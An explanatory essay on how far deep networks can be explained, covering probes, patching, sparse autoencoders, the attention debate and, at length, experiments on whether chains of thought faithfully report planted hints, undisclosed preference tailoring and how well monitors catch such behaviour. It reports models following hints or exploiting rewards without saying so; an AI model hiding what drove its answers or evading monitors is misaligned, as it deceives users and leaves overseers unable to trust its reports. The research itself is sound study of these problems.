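# How far deep networks can be explained, and how to check claims that they have been

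## What does it mean to explain a deep network?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as a photograph or a page of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Developers choose the network's structure, the training data and a measure of error, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the weights until the error is low. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), developers need to design only the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that result. Interpretability is the degree to which people can find out and understand why the trained model behaves as it does.

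The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a fixed number, and passes on the total. Many networks replace a negative total with zero. Suppose a neuron in a network that assesses loan applications receives two inputs, the applicant's number of late payments (2) and her debt ratio, which is the share of her available credit that she has used (0.45). If the weights are 0.5 and 2 and the fixed number is −1, the total is 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 0.45 − 1 = 0.9. For an applicant with the same debt ratio and no late payments, the total is −0.1, which becomes 0. These outputs, 0.9 and 0, are called the neuron's activations. The weights are the same for every applicant, but the activations can differ. Neurons are arranged in layers, with each layer working on the activations of earlier ones, and a "deep" network has many layers.

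Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, do this kind of arithmetic on text. They first split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (one version of Meta's Llama splits "Colosseum" into four). They then turn each token into a long list of numbers, which each layer revises in turn.

A bank could have a language model read each loan application, made up of a form and a short letter, and write "approve" or "refuse". If the model refused an applicant and she asked why, the bank could print every weight and activation, and anyone who repeated the calculation would get the same refusal. Neuroscientists don't have such complete access to a brain. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the network on any input.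 But individual neurons turned out to have no consistent relationship to what the network does.

The printout of the calculation is correct, but it doesn't help the applicant understand why she was refused. The bank can rerun the model with a lower debt ratio to learn what that one change would have done, but the rule behind the refusal, if there is one, has to be shorter than the calculation itself. Sharkey and colleagues say that we understand a network's decision-making when we know enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. Size is only part of what makes this difficult. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with a single layer and 512 neurons, and called it in some sense "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand".

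### Four ways to answer the applicant

One reply is a list of scores from an attribution method, which gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. Here the scores might be 0.6 for the debt ratio, 0.3 for the late payments and 0.1 for the age of her accounts. Some methods compute the scores from the gradient, which measures how far the output would move if each input moved by a tiny amount. Others delete or change parts of the input and measure how the output changes, or fit a simple model to the network's behaviour on very similar applications. The scores hold only locally, so a slightly different application may get quite different ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the scores show which inputs mattered but not what the network did with them. A high score for the debt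 ratio is equally consistent with a network that weighs debt against income and one that refuses everybody with a ratio above 40 per cent.

The applicant may suspect that her age counted against her, although the form never asked for it. An investigator can check whether the network's activations contain information about age by using a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict one fact from the activations. The investigator would take several thousand old applications from people whose ages the bank knows, run them through the network, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to tell applicants over sixty from the rest. If the probe also succeeds on applications it was not trained on, the activations contain information about age.

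The refusal may or may not have depended on that information. A mention of grandchildren in a letter will leave a trace in the activations even if no later layer uses it. Barez and colleagues hold that, on its own, even a simple probe shows only what someone could decode, and that a claim about use requires an intervention. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) records a less strict view, which is common, that a linear probe, the simplest sort, finds what the network uses, while a complex one may infer things the network does not use.

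In ablation, the crudest intervention, the investigator removes an internal part, for instance by setting its activation to zero, and checks whether the refusal turns into an approval. Activation patching replaces the activation with one saved from a run on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists its other names (causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation, causal mediation analysis), so papers that use quite different terms may describe much the same experiment.

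*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), an account of a patching tool for non-experts, describes a standard case with three runs. In the first two, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, the model gets the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter replaces its activation at one layer and one position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to produce "Paris" in that context. If the answer stays "Rome", the information that separates the two prompts was somewhere else.

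For the loan, the two inputs could be the real application and a copy with the debt ratio lowered until the model approves it. Patching between them locates the parts through which the debt ratio had its effect. It doesn't show how the model uses anything the two applications share, such as the late payments. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, patching between prompts about the capitals of France and Italy finds the parts that separate "Rome" from "Paris" but misses whatever makes the answer a city.

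Ablation and patching can disagree about the same part, because patching tests whether the part is sufficient to produce an output and ablation tests whether it is necessary. Suppose two parts of the loan network each carry the signal "high debt", and either is enough to trigger a refusal. Patching that signal into either part turns an approval into a refusal. But ablating either part leaves a refused application refused, because the other part still triggers the refusal. An investigator who ran only one of these experiments would call both parts decisive or both dispensable, depending on which one they ran. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that such cases exist in a simplified mathematical setting and traces them to redundancy.

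A circuit is a set of connected parts that researchers have traced and that together carry out one task. The word has two uses that are easy to confuse. Some researchers look for the smallest set of parts that reproduces a behaviour across a whole dataset, such as every refusal for high debt. Others trace how one input led to one output, and a circuit found this way for this applicant may not hold for the next. Barez and colleagues warn that in both cases it is hard to tell whether the circuit is the whole mechanism or one of several that jointly produce the behaviour.

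The easiest way to explain a model's output is to have the model generate the explanation. Language models can write out steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Here the chain might read, "The debt ratio is 45 per cent, which is high. There are two missed payments. Refuse." The applicant would understand that at once. But this kind of explanation makes no direct use of the model's internals, and research cited by Sharkey and colleagues found that chains of thought are not entirely faithful, meaning that even plausible ones do not always describe accurately what in the model produced the answer. A model might still have some access to its own workings that outsiders lack, but the evidence Barez and colleagues collect on this is mixed. Models can sometimes report a concept that experimenters have inserted into their activations. Yet in one study they predicted their own sampling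 temperature, a setting for how random their output is, no better than they predicted that of other models.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Labeling neurons one by one fails to explain a deep network because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in their small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server). In an older image network, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. If the neuron with the activation of 0.9 for late payments also fires on letters written in Korean, "late-payment neuron" is the wrong name for it, and ablating it disturbs how the network handles both.

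Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting concepts share neurons. A feature is a pattern of activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, each on its own axis. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of arrows, with the arrows in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring arrows in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so the features interfere with each other, and one at full strength also registers at about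 0.31 along each neighbour's arrow. This interference is tolerable if features are rarely present together.

Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and four years later Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove it, because training can favour such neurons even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, each followed by a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the model predicts the right word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two kinds, the model always splits its probability evenly between two words, and the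 loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training reduces the loss, so it favours a neuron that fires for two kinds.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling the mixture apart. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the activations of the first as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, one entry in the dictionary. Each f is the strength of that feature on the current input, and b is a constant. Training penalises the reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths, and the second penalty pushes most of the f's to zero. In the loan network, one application might be represented as 0.8 of "high debt" plus 0.5 of "recent missed payment", with thousands of other features at zero. People or language models name each feature after training by looking at the inputs on which it is most active, and the name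 is a guess until someone tests it.

Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues focused on a version that turned 512 neurons into 4,096 features, but they trained others with between 512 and 131,072 features. They took no position on whether a model really consists of such features or they are a convenient description after the fact.

### Transparent models and explained ones

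All of these methods are post hoc when investigators apply them to a network that was not designed to be explained. The alternative is a model that people can read directly. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), the standard treatment of the difference, separates transparency (how does the model work?) from post hoc explanation (what else can we learn from the model?). Transparency comes in several forms. A model is simulatable if a person can step through the whole calculation, from inputs and weights, in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, weight and intermediate step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns training. We can prove that training a linear model will settle on a single solution, but we can't guarantee in advance that training a deep network will work on a new problem.

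Credit scoring is a standard example of a use for transparent models. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, and cites interpretability as a reason. If such a model had only a few inputs, a bank could show an applicant how much each late payment lowered her score, and she could check the arithmetic.

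Lipton denies, however, that linear models are inherently interpretable. Nobody can step through one with enough inputs, and if the inputs have been heavily processed, their weights have no plain meaning. Weights on familiar inputs can also mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A compact neural network can be more transparent than a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules. A claim that a model is interpretable therefore means little unless it defines interpretability. For post hoc explanations, Lipton also asks for a stated objective and evidence that the explanation meets it. Nobody can simulate a language model with billions of weights by hand, so claims to have explained one depend almost entirely on this kind of evidence.

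### Who is asking

The purpose of an explanation depends on who wants it. An engineer at the bank wants to know whether the model will still work next year, on applicants unlike those in the training data. Lipton gives a medical example of how a model can fail in use. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. This matched the records, but if hospitals had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients could have lost the treatment that had kept them alive. To catch such a problem, an engineer needs to see which associations the model relies on across many cases, and the explanation can be technical.

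A regulator instead wants to know whether refusals depend on a protected characteristic such as race, directly or through a proxy. Neither accuracy figures nor a good explanation of one refusal helps much with this. The regulator needs evidence from the whole population of applicants about whether the network uses race, not only whether its activations encode it. If a probe finds race in the activations, the next step is to ablate that information and see whether decisions change. The regulator also has reason to distrust explanations designed to satisfy people. Lipton gives the example of college admissions, where decisions attributed to "leadership" or "originality" often disguised discrimination.

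The woman who was refused is concerned with a single decision. She wants to strengthen her next application, or to contest the refusal if it rested on a mistake, such as a payment wrongly recorded as late. She needs to know which facts the model relied on and what change would have altered the result, and both statements have to be true of the model. A circuit diagram is no use to her. Her interests can also conflict with the engineer's. Once she knows that the debt ratio counts, she can lower it by asking for a higher credit limit and spending as before. She is no more able to repay, and if enough applicants do the same, the score stops predicting who will repay.

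## How does a faithful explanation differ from a plausible one?

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately describes what in the model produced the behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out this distinction for networks that process language in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They complained that many researchers conflate the two properties, and that most never say which one they are evaluating.

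Suppose the bank's network refused the applicant because her letter mentions her grandchildren. The bank checked this by deleting only the sentence about them, and the network then approved her. Here are four explanations the bank could send her.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | "The model marked you down for mentioning your grandchildren. Without that sentence it approves you." | "Your debt ratio is 45 per cent and you have made two late payments." |
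| **Implausible** | "Unit 212 in layer 17, which responds to that sentence, was at 0.9. With the unit at zero, the model approves you." | "Your letter contains eleven commas." |

The explanation about commas does little harm, because nobody will believe it. The one about unit 212 is useless to the applicant, but an engineer could follow it up. The explanation about her debts is the dangerous one, because every fact in it is correct and a human loan officer might have given the same explanation, so nobody has a reason to test it. She may spend a year paying down her debts, apply again with the same letter, and be refused again. A regulator looking for age discrimination would find nothing in the explanation to investigate.

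Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They say that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the explanation has legal consequences.

A system that produces such explanations is easy to build. The bank could train a second model on its loan officers' past refusal letters and have it write a letter for each refusal by the network. The training rewards resemblance to what officers write, so the letters would sound right, but it doesn't reward agreement with what the network did.

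### Evidence that does not show faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human approval should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. People who understand how the model reached its decision don't need the explanation, and people who don't understand can't tell whether the explanation is right. If fifty loan officers read the letter about the applicant's debts and rate it highly, the bank has measured only how plausible the letter is.

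The same objection applies to scoring explanations by how well they match the facts that experts say justify each decision. The experts identify what the model should have relied on, but a faithful explanation has to identify what it did rely on, even when that was a mistake. If the experts choose the debt ratio, the false explanation gets a perfect score and the true one, about the grandchildren, gets zero.

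Another popular test is whether people make better decisions when they see the explanations, but unfaithful explanations can pass it. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights parts of the input and presents them as the ones that mattered. It highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model more when the highlighting looks sensible, and their decisions improve, even though the highlighted text had nothing to do with the model's answer. Real systems are unlikely to be so extreme, but any correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right will help users, whether or not the explanation is faithful.

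Finally, they treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof, so a model built to be readable has to pass the same tests as a post hoc method.

Tests of faithfulness examine the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on three assumptions: that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, that a model treats similar inputs alike only if its reasoning about them is similar, and that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. Researchers mostly used these assumptions to show that explanation methods were unfaithful, since one counterexample is enough, while proving a method faithful would require covering a vast number of inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to fail such a test in some case, so they proposed measuring degrees of faithfulness rather than giving a pass or fail.

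### The dispute over attention

Attention is an example of a mechanism that people had considered inherently interpretable. In a network that reads text, an attention layer gives each word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It then uses these weights to average the lists of numbers that represent the words. If "debt" has a weight of 0.7 and the rest of a loan applicant's letter shares the other 0.3, it's natural to conclude that the network refused the loan because of the debt.

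In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain an output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the output. They tested both predictions mainly on recurrent networks, an older design that processes text in sequence, so the numbers representing each word also carry information about the words around it.

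On film reviews, attention weights agreed only weakly with gradient-based scores. Their rank correlation averaged about 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between attention weights and scores based on deleting one word at a time was about 0.3. In a simpler network that doesn't mix information between words, the correlation with the gradient-based scores was higher, at about 0.65.

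Jain and Wallace then changed the weights while holding the rest of each trained network fixed. They shuffled the weights at random, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while hardly changing the output. One network had put a high weight on the word "waste" in a negative film review. The search found an alternative that favoured "was", and the network's score for the review stayed at 0.01, which is very negative. Someone who saw only the second set of weights would have attributed the score to "was". One exception was a network that recognised diabetes from patients' hospital notes. Changing its weights usually did change the output, probably because a few words give the diagnosis away.

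Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the altered weights. The component that computes a network's attention weights is trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had bypassed that component and chosen new weights separately for each review, so they had not shown that any network could be trained to produce them. It was also unsurprising that such weights exist, because the average film review in the data has 179 tokens, the network reduces them to a single score, and many sets of weights can produce the same score. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention might provide *an* explanation without providing the only one.

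They ran four experiments of their own, scoring the networks by F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1:

- They forced some networks to give every word the same weight. On one set of news articles, F1 barely moved, from 0.964 to 0.960, so that dataset could not settle anything about attention. On the diabetes notes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting point. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied a great deal between networks anyway, which makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.
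- They trained a whole network to copy another network's outputs while attending to different words. This worked. On film reviews, the copy scored 0.906 against the original's 0.902, with clearly different attention, though the differences were less extreme than those that Jain and Wallace had found by searching for new weights for each review separately.
- They handed various sets of weights to a very simple network that looks at each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the weights from the copy. The copy's weights did as well as the original's on only one of four tasks.

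Both sides were partly right. The learned weights helped the simple network, so they must contain real information about which words matter. But two networks can give nearly the same answers with different attention, and Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that this should make researchers hesitate to read attention as the one faithful account of a decision. Jain and Wallace said that gradient scores are not the ground truth either. The bank's engineers could use a map of attention weights to decide where to run an ablation, but the bank could not honestly give the map to the applicant as the reason it refused her.

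*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of language models, gives similar grounds for caution. It examines what happens when a model is told not to produce a certain word. In the hardest cases, the forbidden word received 1.1 per cent of the model's attention when the model produced it anyway and 1.2 per cent when it complied. The words "Do not" received 0.6 per cent either way, so attention at that point did not distinguish the failures from the successes.

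### The hint experiment

The explanation most users now see is the chain of thought, and many researchers treat it as showing how the model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to make models interpretable. In medical AI, 16 of 42 papers did so.

To test whether this text is faithful, an experimenter needs to know at least one true reason for the model's answer. The hint experiment supplies one. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it in four steps:

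1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question, and record its answer and its chain of thought.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model's answer changed to the one in the hint.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases acknowledge the hint.

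If the hint changes 30 answers out of 100 and 12 of those 30 chains mention it, the rate is 40 per cent. The other 70 questions don't count. A low rate is evidence of unfaithfulness, because the text leaves out something that changed the answer. A high rate is much weaker evidence of faithfulness, since a text that mentions the hint may still be wrong about everything else. Some answers will change by chance, so a careful experiment needs to measure how often the model picks the hinted answer without any hint.

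In 2023, Turpin and colleagues established the experimental design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They planted biases in their prompts, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the answers to the example questions in a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their explanations did not mention it. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that the stated reasoning could not be the whole cause of the answer, because it stayed roughly the same across similar cases while the answer changed with the bias.

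Those models wrote out steps because the prompt asked them to. Newer "reasoning models" learn in training to write long chains of thought, but these can also be unfaithful. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains tended to be longer than the faithful ones. Chen and colleagues also found that when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models learned to do so but mentioned it in under 2 per cent of cases.

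Young repeated the experiment on twelve models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain acknowledged the hint, and the table shows the rates for some of the models.

| Model | Chen and colleagues (2025) | Young |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 74.8% |
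| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | not tested | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | not tested | 84.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | not tested | 68.3% |
| QwQ-32B | not tested | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | not tested | 39.7% |

Young suggests that the two figures for DeepSeek-R1 differ because his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and his judge accepted more as an acknowledgement. Changing the judge alone can change the rate substantially. The rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent on the same chains of thought when Young used keyword matching, followed by a panel of three models for the unclear cases. So a rate for one model means little without the wording of the hints and the judge's instructions.

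Acknowledgement also varied with the kind of hint. Across all twelve models, the chains acknowledged 79.4 per cent of the effective hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5 per cent of those telling the model that it had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of chains mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. If the bank showed the applicant only the final answer, she could miss a reason that the model had written in its chain.

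### Results for the models of 2026

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, ran a version of the experiment on eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each model 60 difficult science questions that it could usually answer, and planted a wrong answer in a tag beside each question. They then counted how often the model gave the planted answer without mentioning the tag, and subtracted how often it chose that answer with no hint. The result ranged from 3 percentage points, for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b, to 38 points for GPT-5.5. These figures are shares of all the questions, so they aren't directly comparable to the rates in the table, but they show that the problem did not disappear with newer models.

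The same team followed one open model, OLMo-3, through its stages of training. After training on example answers, the model followed hints most often but also disclosed them most often. In its chain of thought, it would typically derive the right answer, point out the conflict with the hint, and then give the hinted answer anyway. After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between pairs of answers, it followed fewer hints. But when it did follow one, it more often argued for the hinted answer as if it had worked that answer out. This later text would convince more readers, but it is less faithful. Dhoot and colleagues don't claim that other models develop in the same way.

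In most of these experiments the hint is in the user's message. Models that work as agents also read emails, files and search results, which they fetch with software tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the source makes a difference. The researchers asked 15 open models questions on contested matters, such as whether a county should resettle refugees, and included signs of the user's views. They put the same text either in the user's message or in a tool's output. Some signs stated the preference outright, while others, such as a browsing history, required the model to infer it.

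Gema and colleagues required the chain of thought to state an intention to tailor the answer to the user's preference, a stricter standard than mentioning the cue. On all 15 models, chains met this standard less often when the preference came from a tool rather than the user's message, and less often when the model had to infer it. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for one of the OLMo models. They also instructed the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and say how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap in undisclosed tailoring on seven models and widened it on four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because disclosure got worse for preferences in the user's message. Having a loan model look up an applicant's file itself would resemble the tool condition, where the chains of thought disclosed least.

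### Does it help if the model needs the text?

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint experiment confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A network's computation is spread over many parts working at once, so any short narrative has to leave most of it out. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. Their objection is fair for minor omissions, but it is less persuasive when the omitted fact changed the answer, as the experiment is designed to ensure. An explanation that lists the applicant's debts but leaves out the grandchildren is also incomplete, and it would still lead her to fix the wrong thing.

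Another reply is that the omissions are real but depend on how hard the task is. A model can take a simple hint into account while it processes the prompt, without writing anything down. If a task is too hard for that, the model has to use its chain of thought as working space, and the working should be visible. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished text that rationalises an answer the model has already reached from text that carries out the computation. They replaced the simple hint with a rule that the model had to work through to find the hinted answer. According to Dhoot and colleagues' summary, the Gemini models tested then followed the hint barely more often than chance, and often mentioned it when they did.

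METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, made a similar case in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave three models maths problems they could not solve, with clues to the answers, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice letters, which made lucky guesses unlikely. Some clues stated the answer, and others required a calculation. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model had to write out its reasoning to use the clue, and found only three in which the chain of thought plausibly omitted both the main steps and any mention of the clue.

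That result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. In one of METR's imaginary examples, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful in the relaxed sense because the whole calculation is there, although the model misstates where it came from. The strict standard requires the model to acknowledge the clue, and by that standard the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues.

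The relaxed standard suits METR's purpose, which is monitoring. A monitor is a person or program that reads the chain of thought to catch unwanted behaviour, and monitorability is how well this works. The text only has to contain enough to reveal the behaviour. METR had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the problems, chains and answers without seeing the clues. It detected 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of those that didn't. It did about as well when the clue simply stated the answer. The applicant, however, needs to know why she was actually refused, and a chain with a dream in place of the reason would not give her that.

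METR's figures also come from favourable conditions. The models often ignored the clues, so METR used an unusual prompt to make them rely on the clues, which it acknowledged could have made them mention the clues more often. A model that gives the answer to a problem it can't solve is also likely to leave an obvious gap where the solution should be, while tailoring an answer to someone's politics leaves no such gap. When Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna try to detect such tailoring, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving it the chain of thought as well as the answer raised its score by at most 0.02.

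Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind had used only Gemini models, so the eleven models that Dhoot and colleagues tested are a better check on the argument. Its central prediction held well beyond the Gemini models. When the hints needed a calculation, the rate at which models followed them without disclosing it fell close to chance for most of the eleven. For GPT-5.5, it dropped from 38 points above chance to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 still often followed the complex hints, but almost always disclosed it. Qwen3.5-122B stayed 17 points above chance, but its complex hint was of a different kind, so its figure isn't directly comparable.

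The explanation for the result is less certain. Dhoot and colleagues could not tell whether the models were unable to work out a complex hint silently or were less inclined to follow a hint once they had to reason about it in writing. They also tried five kinds of complex hint and measured how much writing improved each model's accuracy at decoding them. This improvement did not correlate with how often models disclosed the hint, though it should have if models disclose because they need the text. Models usually wrote out their reasoning even when they could have decoded the hint without writing. The researchers conjecture that training has made this a habit, and warn that training a model against a monitor could remove it.

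Whether a model needs to write out its reasoning depends on the model as well as the task. For multiplying large numbers, writing raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.8 by at most 12 percentage points, and that of GPT-5.5 by 44 to 56 points. A company that relies on the necessity argument would therefore have to test it on its own model and task, and retest it whenever the model changes.

The argument may not apply to many everyday decisions. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), which reviews earlier results and adds its own experiments, concludes that prompting a model to reason in steps helps substantially only with mathematical, logical or algorithmic problems. The models it covers are now old, but the bank's decision to refuse an applicant with a debt ratio of 45 per cent and a letter about her grandchildren doesn't look like a hard calculation. A capable model could reach that decision before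 writing any reasoning.

There is some evidence that models do this. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who applied probes to a model's activations before it had written any of its chain of thought. The probes predicted whether the model would use a hint as accurately as a monitor that read the entire chain. Probe results alone don't prove that the model had already settled on its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) goes further, citing findings by Boppana and colleagues that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

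Even when a model needs its chain of thought, the text may leave out something that affected the answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that showing a model relies on its written steps does not show that it relies on nothing else. A loan model might need to write out a repayment schedule to get the arithmetic right, yet the mention of grandchildren could still change its decision without appearing in the written steps.

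Chain-of-thought monitorability can also get worse from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI said that in its own evaluations GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than previous models, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

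## Is interpretability a matter of degree?

The hint experiments report rates. A model that acknowledges 40 per cent of the hints it follows counts as more faithful than one that acknowledges 25 per cent. These rates summarise many explanations, but a single explanation can also be more or less complete. The argument for this goes as follows:

1. Every explanation of a large network that people can use leaves something out.
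2. An explanation can leave out more or less.
3. So explanations of large networks are partial, and people can compare them.

The argument that interpretability is a matter of degree holds up fairly well. But explanations are hard to compare, because they leave out different kinds of things and no single scale ranks them all.

### What every explanation leaves out

Jacovi and Goldberg support the first premise by arguing that an explanation only approximates the model's reasoning. By definition it loses information, so on some inputs it will differ from what the model does. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that nobody is likely to find.

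Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives a short proof of a similar claim. Rao treats the model and the explanation as functions that turn inputs into outputs, and measures each one's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Suppose the shortest program for the bank's loan model is a million bits long, and an explanation of the model takes a thousand bits. If the explanation agreed with the model on every application, it would be a thousand-bit program for the model, which contradicts the assumption. So the two must disagree on at least one application.

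The proof concerns the complexity of what a network computes, which may have little to do with its size. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, give the example of a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number. "Drop the minus sign" describes its outputs exactly, however many weights it has. Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program for a large language model, but if the model can name the capital of almost every country, an exact description of it must include those capitals. The premise is therefore safe for large language models but false for some other networks. Rao also compares only outputs, and a rule that always gave the right output could still be wrong about how the network reached it.

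Erasmus and colleagues would reject the premise if it didn't include the words "that people can use". In their view, the bank's printout of every weight and activation already explains the refusal, just as the laws of magnetism explain why a steel ball rolls towards a magnet. A more complex network needs a longer explanation, but it is still an explanation. Complexity can make it harder to understand, and understanding depends partly on the person. The dispute is mostly about the word "explanation", since both sides agree that the applicant needs something shorter.

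Erasmus and colleagues call the process of producing that shorter version "interpretation" and classify it in three ways. One is whether it is total or partial. A partial interpretation, which need not be incomplete, changes the explanation but not what is explained, as when the bank replaces the printout with a rule that accounts for the same refusal. A total interpretation changes both. For example, an explanation of why a network responds to a variable v becomes an explanation of why it responds to white tissue on a mammogram.

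Interpretations can also be global or local. A local one explains only some of the cases that the original explained. For example, "it returns its input" is a local explanation of the absolute-value network that is completely accurate for positive numbers.

An interpretation may be approximate, giving outputs similar to the network's, or isomorphic, giving the network's structure in a different form. An isomorphic interpretation loses nothing, but it only helps if the reader finds the new form easier to understand. For example, a decision tree, which is a flow chart of questions, can imitate a network to any accuracy, but trees that imitate useful networks closely tend to be very large. Researchers can limit the tree's size, but this makes it less accurate.

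### Leaving out more or less

Sokol and Flach (2021) also use decision trees as their example in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, which argues that understanding lies on a continuous spectrum. Someone who knows how to follow a tree and what its questions mean can understand a small one. As the tree grows, a drawing of it remains accurate, but fewer people can reason about it, and no single extra question turns it into a black box. An algorithm can do some of the reasoning for people. For example, it could search a large tree for an application similar to a refused one but with the opposite result, and show the refused applicant the difference.

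They summarise their view in a formula:

Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Background Knowledge)

People understand a model by reasoning about what they can see in it, using what they already know. The same decision tree can therefore be clear to an engineer and misleading to an applicant. Sokol and Flach cite a study in which people without technical training wrongly assumed that the question at the top of a tree was the most important one.

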